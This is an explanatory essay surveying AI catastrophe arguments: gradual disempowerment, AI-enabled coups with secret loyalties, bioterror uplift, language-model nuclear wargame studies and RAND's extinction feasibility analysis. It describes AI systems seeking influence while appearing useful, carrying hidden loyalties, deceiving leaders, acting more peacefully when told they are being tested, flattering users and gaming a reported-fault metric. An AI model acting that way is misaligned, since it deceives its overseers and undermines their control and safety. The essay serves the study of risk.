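When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it faster in others. People without wages have less money to spend on political parties, newspapers and lawsuits. A government that depends on AI companies for revenue is more likely to write rules that suit them, which speeds up automation. If most films and articles present handing decisions to AI as normal, fewer voters object.

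The same connections could protect people, since voters who start out with money and power can use each to defend the other. The loss of influence therefore needs an initial cause, which in this argument is the replacement of human labour and thought. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues also assume today's institutions serve people well enough for corrections to work. If those institutions don't, people would start with weaker defences than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

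People could also start losing influence before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. For example, a novelist who lets an AI system make most of the choices might publish ten books a year and outsell everyone who writes one. Culture would then increasingly reflect choices that no person made, even though every book had a person's name on the cover.

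### How it could happen without a hostile AI

Suppose one bank's committee takes a day to decide on a loan, and a rival's AI system takes a second. The slower bank loses customers until it replaces its committee with AI too. Its new system does what the bank wants and hides nothing, and the staff could switch it off, but the bank would then go out of business. If every bank, ministry and newspaper makes the same choice, people lose influence over lending, policy and news, even though every AI system obeys its owner.

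This is why Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence don't affect this argument, because it doesn't assume that any AI system seeks power.

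The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an earlier version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), which starts from the difference between what people can measure and what they care about. Trial and error can teach a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because anyone can check how Bob voted. Teaching a system to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because nobody can quickly judge the result.

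Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. A police force that rewards its AI for reducing reported crime might get fewer burglaries at first, and later find that the system is suppressing complaints. People would fix some of these failures by choosing better measures. Eventually choosing measures would become too complicated for them, and they would hand that job to AI too. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and thinks there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, AI systems pursue slightly wrong goals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even to systems that do what their owners ask.

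The rest of Christiano's essay describes something closer to a takeover. Training might also produce systems that seek influence, and these would make themselves useful for as long as that helped them gain it. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might set off so many failures at once that people couldn't recover. People could also lose control without visible destruction, if generals issued an order and their automated army ignored it.

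In comments below the essay, Christiano told the researcher Carl Shulman that the quiet period might last only about a year before robots took over. Shulman argued that such a period would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the remaining problems, and people who had lost the ability to fix them would soon lose nearly everything. Duvenaud, too, thinks society will most likely get partway along the gradual path before an alignment failure or a faster takeover. The two pathways therefore overlap, and adding their probabilities would count some futures twice.

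### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has one source, such as a misaligned superintelligence that can reach every important system at once. An accumulative catastrophe begins with many AI systems that each do limited damage. The damage spreads across society and weakens it, until a shock it would otherwise have survived causes a permanent collapse.

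Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

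Kasirzadeh's scenario differs from Kulveit's, which could end with every power station running and everyone well fed. In Sienicki and Sienicki's sum, Kasirzadeh's scenario belongs to *c* × (1 − *q*), the catastrophes from which people fail to recover, while Kulveit's belongs to *g*.

Kasirzadeh therefore has to explain why people wouldn't recover, as they did after earlier civilisations fell. She answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, and mentions how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but the world's economy recovered from the pandemic, so it is only a weak reason to expect a crisis to last. Her practical advice doesn't depend on this argument. A central authority might watch for a dangerous superintelligence, but regulators in many sectors would have to share what they saw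 to notice accumulating damage, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

### What would make the loss permanent

Even a very large loss of influence isn't permanent if people have a realistic way to reverse it. Medieval serfs had very little influence, but their descendants gained a lot. Workers could go on strike, and rulers needed soldiers who might change sides. If Duvenaud is right about why democracy spread, people gained influence by using the same leverage that AI would remove, so past recoveries give less reason to expect another one.

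Dependence would also make the change hard to undo. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to 100 billion employees doing the work people had delegated to them. People would have nobody else to do that work, and the employees would be powerful enough to stop people from taking it back. A country that gave decisions back to people might fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

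One way to judge whether a loss of influence is permanent is to ask whether people could reverse it if nearly everyone wanted to. They probably could if people still staffed the army and the power stations, even after decades with little say. If AI systems ran both, a parliament might keep its legal authority but be unable to enforce its decisions.

Disempowerment might eventually lead to extinction if people lost access to the land, food and energy they need. Duvenaud expects a comfortable period first, in which goods become very cheap and nobody has much reason to take more from people. The danger would come after the machine economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce. He imagines a government coming to think that a family living in luxury on an acre of land is selfish to use energy that could run millions of virtual beings. This part of the argument is speculative,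 and Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit in *Why do we need social singularity?* for describing societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, regulation and revolt.

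People respond to what they believe about a technology, as well as to what it does. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of future AI could disrupt politics long before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such a disruption a "social singularity", and thinks a prediction of superintelligence could prove false because people respond by preventing superintelligence.

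He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the Luddites did. He expects others to support AI because their jobs depend on it or they have grown attached to AI companions. The United States, China and the European Union also have different laws and institutions, so he doubts that AI would spread through them at the same speed or with the same results.

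This is a good objection to the claim that the decline would be smooth, but Jedlička's own examples don't show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites lost, and he notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. If conflict becomes more likely, *g* may fall while *c*, the probability of a violent catastrophe, rises.

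Kulveit and colleagues did briefly consider revolt, and assumed that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it. Duvenaud described a harsher version a year before Jedlička's paper. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and plenty of time to block roads, he argued, a government that allowed today's freedom to protest would collapse. Governments have so far had to let people move freely because they needed them to get to work, and that reason would disappear. In his account, effective resistance would cause governments to crack down. Jedlička's case is therefore much stronger for the years before governments can automate their police and armies.

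### Could people own, vote or regulate their way out?

Davidson's main objection is that people can lose their wages without losing their wealth. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners. Automation raises the total to 1,000 and cuts wages to zero. If people own all the machines, their total income has gone up tenfold. Davidson argues that even if AI systems earned wages, companies could make more AI systems so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. People who didn't understand the new economy could have AI systems invest for them.

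Duvenaud replies that owners have lost out before. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution went to other people. Kings once had great power and are now figureheads. The royal example is weaker than it seems, because the way kings lost power looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I after a civil war, and other kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused.

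A better reply is that property is only worth something while a state protects it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on investments has nothing to fall back on. Owners might also keep their wealth without controlling how it is used. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world. And the owners in the example above could be few. If a tenth of the population owned nearly all the machines, most people would lose almost everything while total human income rose tenfold.

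Everyone else would then have to rely on politics. Duvenaud expects candidates to promise that AI will never take people's jobs, then find once in office that they can't slow automation without losing to other countries. Voters would replace them with politicians who faced the same pressure. Davidson replies that nobody has shown the pressure to be that strong. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate companies, and people would have years to respond as the problem became clearer.

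Davidson compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation between rivals. Suppose two countries each gain 3 points a year if both keep people in control, and 1 point a year if both race to automate. A country that races alone gains 5 and leaves the other with nothing. In any single year, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if each punishes cheating by racing from then on, a cheater gains 2 once and loses 2 every year afterwards, so cooperation can last. Cooperation breaks down if countries can't detect cheating, or if one year's lead is enough to win permanently, because the other country then has no chance to punish the cheater. Davidson's optimism about regulation therefore depends on AI progress being slow enough that no country can win outright in one step.

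### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

Davidson also finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the AI companies, could lose power without noticing. If researchers had solved alignment, these leaders would have truthful, superintelligent advisers who could warn them and help them negotiate a way to avoid it.

Much depends on whom the AI advisers serve. A system loyal to a finance ministry might help the ministry resist its minister. Leaders could avoid this by making government systems loyal to them personally, but they would then have enormous personal power. An accurate warning also doesn't remove the pressure to compete, and a leader might choose to stay rich and powerful for another twenty years and leave the consequences to others.

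Davidson himself describes how people might ignore good advice. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models for customers. Many customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who hand over the most control to AI get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify their choice. Some people still pay for truthful AI, but the rest treat its warnings as an insult, and the cautious group's share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

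He still doubts that AI would stay in this middle state, harmless enough not to seize power but too badly aligned to protect people's interests. Millions of AI systems, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person, could spend those years improving alignment. Shulman made a similar point in 2019. The objection is strong if people want the problem solved, but much weaker if they have come to prefer the flattering systems.

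Davidson also questions whether handing over control would be bad. If AI systems were wiser and kinder than people, refusing their help might be like letting a ten-year-old make a country's most important decisions. Duvenaud would rather people kept the choice, since they could still hand over more control later if that turned out to be best. The two could agree on a great deal of delegation if people could take it back, because it would not permanently disempower them.

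Davidson guesses that if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of *all* humans is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in human hands. His objections apply much more strongly to the few people who own the machines and control the state than to everyone else. Ordinary competition could leave those few with nearly all the power, even if they never tried to seize it.

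## The argument that people would use AI to seize power or kill on a large scale

Some people might use AI to seize power, or to kill far more people than a small group could before. In these scenarios the AI system does what someone asks, so solving misalignment wouldn't prevent them, and a perfectly obedient system could make some of them easier.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, racing between competitors, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI. Malicious use includes bioterrorism, as well as surveillance and censorship that concentrate power irreversibly. Racing includes armies automating because their rivals might, which could let an accident escalate into war before anyone can intervene. Later work examines how each could happen, and some of it tests how AI models behave in simulated wars.

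### Coups that need very few people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted a commando unit to storm the Russian parliament, but members of the unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn others. If AI systems did these jobs, plotters would no longer need the consent of the people who do them now.

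Suppose a plot needs 200 officers, and each has a 2% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 200, or just under 2%. If AI systems replace all but ten of the officers, that chance rises to 82%. This calculation assumes that each officer decides independently, whereas real soldiers watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning. Still, a conspiracy is much safer for its members when it needs fewer of them. The army might have bought the AI systems years earlier simply because they were cheaper or better than soldiers.

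The simplest danger is an AI system that openly obeys one person. A soldier can refuse an illegal order, but if a head of state insists that military AI follow his instructions even when they break the law, nobody in the chain of command can refuse them.

A system could also have a *secret loyalty*, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while really serving someone else, such as an executive at the company that trained it. This resembles the deceptive system Carlsmith described, except that a person puts the hidden goal there deliberately. The system would behave normally until the person it secretly served needed it. Davidson and his co-authors add that AI systems will help to build their successors, so a loyalty inserted once could spread to later systems. A coup wouldn't require the loyalty to reach the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed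 out of the way.

Plotters would also benefit from exclusive access to the most capable systems, which might be limited to a few people at a leading company or in a government project. If those systems also speed up AI research, a small lead could become a large one. The group would then have the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers who wouldn't leak its plans. It might win over the existing army, build forces of its own, or take office legally and then dismantle the courts and elections that could remove it.

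Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect the systems for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the same capabilities. They also want military systems to obey the law. These measures would restore some of the refusals that are lost when AI replaces people, but a system that can refuse its commander is also harder to correct when its judgement is wrong, which is the worry in the misalignment argument. Shared access avoids this problem because it relies on people to check each other.

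A successful coup is not yet an existential catastrophe, because the dictatorship may still end. Past dictatorships have ended because the ruler died and his heirs quarrelled, because insiders or the army turned on him, because the public revolted, or because another country defeated him. Automated forces and mass surveillance could make betrayal and revolt much harder. A ruler might even order AI systems to enforce his wishes after his death, so that reformers would lose the chance a succession normally gives them. That possibility is more speculative, because the systems would have to keep the same aims through centuries of repairs and upgrades.

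The best reason to expect that people could eventually recover from an AI-enabled coup is that a coup captures only one state. Other countries would still have their own governments, weapons and AI, and they would have good reason to fear the new regime. The regime would be permanent only if it came to dominate the whole world, or if the other powers became similar dictatorships and stayed that way.

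This protection is weakest in the exclusive-access scenario. If a group's AI systems were far enough ahead of everyone else's to let it take over a leading AI power, the same lead might let it overpower foreign rivals. The chance that a coup becomes permanent therefore depends mainly on the size of that lead. If several countries have comparable AI, a coup in one of them would be a national disaster, but the other countries could outlast it.

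A permanent world dictatorship leaves at least one human in charge, so it isn't permanent disempowerment if that term means that *every* human loses control. For nearly everyone else, the difference would hardly matter. Under Bostrom's broader definition, such a dictatorship could still be an existential catastrophe, like the totalitarian regime in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example.

### How many people could attempt a mass killing

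On 20 March 1995, members of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, and that the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. Its members had a motive to kill far more people but lacked the ability to do it.

AI could narrow this gap by explaining, planning and correcting work that now takes years of training. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, and that AI assistants could multiply it many times over. Only experiments can show how much AI helps novices in biology, but the argument requires only that the number of capable people rises and that a small fraction of them want to cause a pandemic.

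Suppose one capable person in a million attempts an attack in any given year. With 30,000 capable people, the chance of at least one attempt is about 3%. With 3 million, it is about 95%, even though each person is no more likely to attack. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, though, and the real fraction may change as the group grows. Someone who learns from a chatbot may lack the colleagues and career that might restrain a person who has spent ten years in laboratories. But an attempt may fail. Aum had money and trained scientists and still fell very far short of its aim.

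Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends this argument to any technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

Bostrom's main example is nuclear fission. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. It turned out to require several kilograms of material that is difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have done it with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might have tried to suppress physics, but other scientists would have rediscovered the secret, and governments couldn't have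 confiscated all the world's glass and metal. He thinks people would sooner or later have destroyed many cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

Three conditions make such a technology dangerous. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone abhors. Countries can't reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If enough people have the means, some of them will almost certainly belong to this group.

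The number of attackers needed to destroy civilisation depends on how much damage each can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If they could instead use that year to make a biological weapon that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. A weapon that kills fewer people could still destroy civilisation, but only if it is so easy to use that hundreds of attacks follow.

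The economist Robin Hanson replied, in a post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had seen no data series for guns, germs, hacking or any similar danger showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker against a warning about something new, because a black ball would not have to appear in the earlier data. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains one, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

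Defenders would also have AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and warns that AI may increase all three, partly by leaving less time to respond. If each rose by half, the risk would more than triple. But even ten times as many attackers would add no risk if better detection, vaccines and emergency planning reduced vulnerability and consequence enough to compensate. The federation recommends keeping the capabilities that most favour attackers from spreading while defenders strengthen their own systems, and it doesn't assume that catastrophe is inevitable.

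Bostrom's conclusion is also weaker than a prediction of existential catastrophe. He counts civilisation as devastated if 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. If 15% of people died today, about seven billion would remain. He mentions a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but does not adopt it. An attacker who wanted extinction would need a weapon that reached everyone, and researchers have studied whether a pathogen could do this. After the first attack, survivors would also isolate themselves, guard laboratories and watch anyone who might try again.

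Bostrom does suggest how a series of attacks could prevent recovery. In his worst version of the bomb story, societies break up into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can make a bomb any more. The survivors remember the recipe, so the attacks can resume once their descendants learn to make glass and generate electricity again. An AI-assisted weapon could have this effect only if it stayed easy to make after the data centres and supply chains had gone, which seems unlikely if attackers needed AI because the work was hard. A written recipe might outlast the AI that produced it, but following it would still take materials and equipment.

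Some defences against mass killing could help a dictator. Bostrom says that a general defence against weapons that are very easy to make would need constant surveillance of everyone, as well as far stronger global governance. A group that seized control of that system, unlike an ordinary coup leader, could watch the whole world and would have no foreign rival to fear. Narrower measures, such as restricting access to certain laboratory equipment, protect against fewer weapons but would help a dictator much less.

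### Why rivals might delegate a war to AI

Governments could also cause a catastrophe that none of them wanted. Bostrom describes a world in which the side that launches its nuclear weapons first escapes mostly unharmed. Suppose a government expects to suffer 20 units of damage if it strikes first and 100 if its rival does. It would then suffer less on average by striking first whenever it thinks the rival is more than 20% likely to attack. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear of an attack gives the other more reason to fear one.

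During the Cold War, submarines made this less dangerous because an attacker couldn't expect to destroy them all and so would face retaliation. If a government would also lose 90 units by striking first, it has to be 90% sure of being attacked before it gains anything by doing so. A technology that made submarines easy to track could lower that threshold again.

AI could add to the fear by leaving less time for decisions. If one country's systems can plan and launch an attack in minutes, its rival may not have time to convene its cabinet. The rival might therefore let its own AI respond automatically, which would give the first country a reason to do the same. Inspectors can count missiles, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody can currently verify whether an advanced AI model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic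 escalation. Each side would have to guess how the other's system would behave in a crisis.

Delay has mattered before. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact. As Hendrycks and colleagues tell it, the captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and on other submarines in the area their agreement would have been enough to launch. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders. An AI system wouldn't have been affected by the heat that was making sailors faint, but it might have treated the two officers' agreement as permission to fire.

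### What language models do in simulated wars

Researchers have begun to test what AI would do by having language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, but a 2025 study of 12 later models had similar results.

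Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a much more detailed test in which three models played 21 nuclear crisis games against each other and against copies of themselves. On every turn, both players secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie. The table shows how often each model reached a given level of escalation at least once in a game.

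| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear war | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a move at the nuclear level. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

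All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme action, and a rule that simulates accidents replaced it with the worst one. Only the player whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident. These cases are a small illustration of how an accident can start an all-out war when mutual fear has already brought two sides close to one.

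GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons more often under a deadline, in all of its games with a time limit compared with 17% of those without one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the whole cause.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result. League and Dawson placed two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis and let the AI players set their own aims and describe their own moves. The players avoided war, even when one side had received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the models or the design of the game caused the escalation. But real governments usually have aims in a crisis, and often deadlines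 too, so neither condition is a reason to dismiss the results.

The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of a continuing game and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. This conflicts less with Payne's 95% than it seems to, because his games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average. If each player had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, about 48% of such games would include a nuclear strike.

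The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. For 24% of the questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a leader who asked once would not know how much of the advice was chance. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which they cite, found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

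Users can reduce escalation fairly easily, at least in some models. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model. Reducing the randomness of its output cut its average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result shows that escalation isn't a fixed property of language models, but a government in a real crisis might write instructions that increase escalation.

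Good behaviour in a test may also be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, and their average answer was 20.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. When he added one sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. He doesn't claim that they were deceiving anyone. But if an AI military adviser is told that it is being tested for safety, it could look much more peaceful than it would be in use.

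These experiments are therefore good evidence that present models can escalate and that small changes in a prompt can matter a great deal, but poor evidence about how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) warns that in some wargames a language model both plays the countries and decides the results of their actions, so its decisions as referee may cause some of the escalation. It argues that nobody should use such games to guide policy without a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the use is safe. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with their models' answers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise offers some protection, but a person with three minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation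 may have little real control over the decision.

Even if such a war began, the governments fighting it would have no reason to pursue the survivors, because killing people in neutral countries wouldn't help them defeat a rival. Someone who wants everyone dead would have a reason, as would a misaligned AI that treats people as an obstacle. Extinction from war would have to come from side effects such as famine. The wargames simulate the crisis but not the years after it, so they can't show whether those effects would kill everyone or prevent recovery.

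## Feasibility studies: could AI kill everyone?

Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would happen to the survivors of a war or an attack. Three researchers at the research organisation RAND addressed this problem in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025). They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

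Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained its limits in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They weren't interested in disasters that left survivors.

The hypothesis is easier to defend than it sounds, because a scenario can be a serious threat without being a conclusive one. The team also examined only three known dangers, whereas some people expect a superintelligence to invent new technology to kill everyone. Three people's failure to think of a way to do this is weak evidence that a superintelligence couldn't. The study's findings about each danger are more useful than its test of the hypothesis.

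### Nuclear war, disease and heat

The nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team expected some people to survive even if an AI system launched every warhead, because there are too few to hit everyone directly or irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. In *Extinction of the human species*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that some scholars think people could survive even an impact of that size, though the philosopher Toby Ord thinks one would carry a high risk of extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave people much less able to respond to other threats.

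*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) summarises three ways the RAND team considered that AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, or an AI system could deceive leaders with false messages or technical data, or gain unauthorised control of the weapons. These routes affect how likely a nuclear war is much more than how many people would survive it.

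The team took disease more seriously. A pathogen that infected all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99% of them would leave about 820,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually restore the population. To leave only 5,000 survivors, the pathogen would have to kill 99.99994% of people.

The distribution of survivors also matters. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million people would have a hundred survivors and a small town might have one, who could die for lack of help. In practice, many survivors would probably live together in places the disease never reached.

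No known epidemic has come close to these figures. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but even that death rate leaves a thousand times as many survivors as one of 99.99%.

Engineered pathogens could be worse than natural ones. The RAND team judged that pathogens could probably be made to kill nearly everyone, and that AI could help spread them around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and an attacker would have to find and kill them. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but couldn't rule it out. Other researchers disagree widely about the risk from engineered pathogens, with or without AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that one pair of biosecurity researchers considers the chance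 of extinction extremely low, while Ord puts the risk as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century.

The clearest extinction threat the team found was deliberate heating of the planet. People could survive warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles, but industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable.

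The team accepted that this might disprove their hypothesis, but according to The Sociable they also found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". An AI system would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide it from international monitors. Factories of that size need raw materials, electricity and workers, which would give many people a chance to notice. The physics of the scenario is therefore more convincing than AI's role in it.

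An attacker could also combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill everyone. If a pandemic left 820,000 people and a second disaster killed 99% of those, about 8,200 would remain. The second disaster would probably kill a smaller share than that, because the survivors of the first would tend to live in the places hardest to reach. But according to the RAND report, a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so a group large enough to recover might still die out.

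### What an AI system would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would fail to exterminate humanity unless it had four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical factories;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people.

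They considered it plausible that someone could build an AI system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. But they thought none of their scenarios could happen by accident.

Requiring that an AI system have human extinction as its objective may be too strict. According to the misalignment argument, AI systems would have a reason to seek power, which isn't the same as a reason to want everyone dead. But people could die as a side effect of what an AI system does for other reasons. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions a system that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale without caring whether people survive, much as a company that dams a river doesn't set out to kill the animals in the valley. The RAND team is probably right that nobody would carry out their three scenarios by accident, but a system powerful enough to rebuild the planet for its own purposes might kill everyone without intending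 to.

The ability to operate without people may be the hardest of the four to acquire. Koçak and colleagues reconstructed one argument that if civilisation collapsed, an AI system that needed human infrastructure would stop working while some people survived. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a "self-sufficient" population of AI systems could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, manufacture chips and build the robots that did all this work.

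In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra says she thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. Lee expects physical machines to improve much more slowly than software, because robots break down and their hands are far less capable than human ones. He also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

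Cotra replies that robots mainly lack good enough minds, and that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI in the skills whose scarcity limits chip production. She also thinks a superintelligence might replace robots with tiny self-replicating machines that resemble living cells. Much of their disagreement is about whether greater intelligence can make up for a shortage of equipment and practical experience.

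Self-sufficiency matters less if nobody needs the AI system to survive. A cult that wanted to kill everyone, for example, might not care whether its system survived. Vermeer's team still thought the system would have to keep running to pursue the isolated survivors of a pandemic. The team leaves this requirement out of its minimum for the heating scenario, which makes sense because the gases would go on heating the planet after the AI had stopped.

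### Six barriers between a failure and extinction

The RAND study mostly examines what happens once an attack is under way and some people are trying to survive it. Sienicki and Sienicki also examine what would have to go wrong before then, and describe six barriers, any of which might stop a misaligned system from causing an existential catastrophe. Suppose a company sells an AI system that runs electricity grids. The barriers could fail as follows.

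1. *Technical alignment* fails because the system learns to keep the number of reported faults low instead of keeping the grid in good condition.
2. *Evaluation* fails because the company tests the system on one grid at a time, and the problem appears only when it runs several connected grids.
3. *Containment* fails because operators find it convenient to let the system change settings without their approval.
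4. *Governance* fails because a regulator hears about the problem but allows the system anyway, since foreign competitors already use similar ones.
5. *Intervention* fails because engineers notice the danger late and can't switch the system off without cutting power to hospitals.
6. *Preservation or recovery* fails because people can't survive the damage, or can never undo it.

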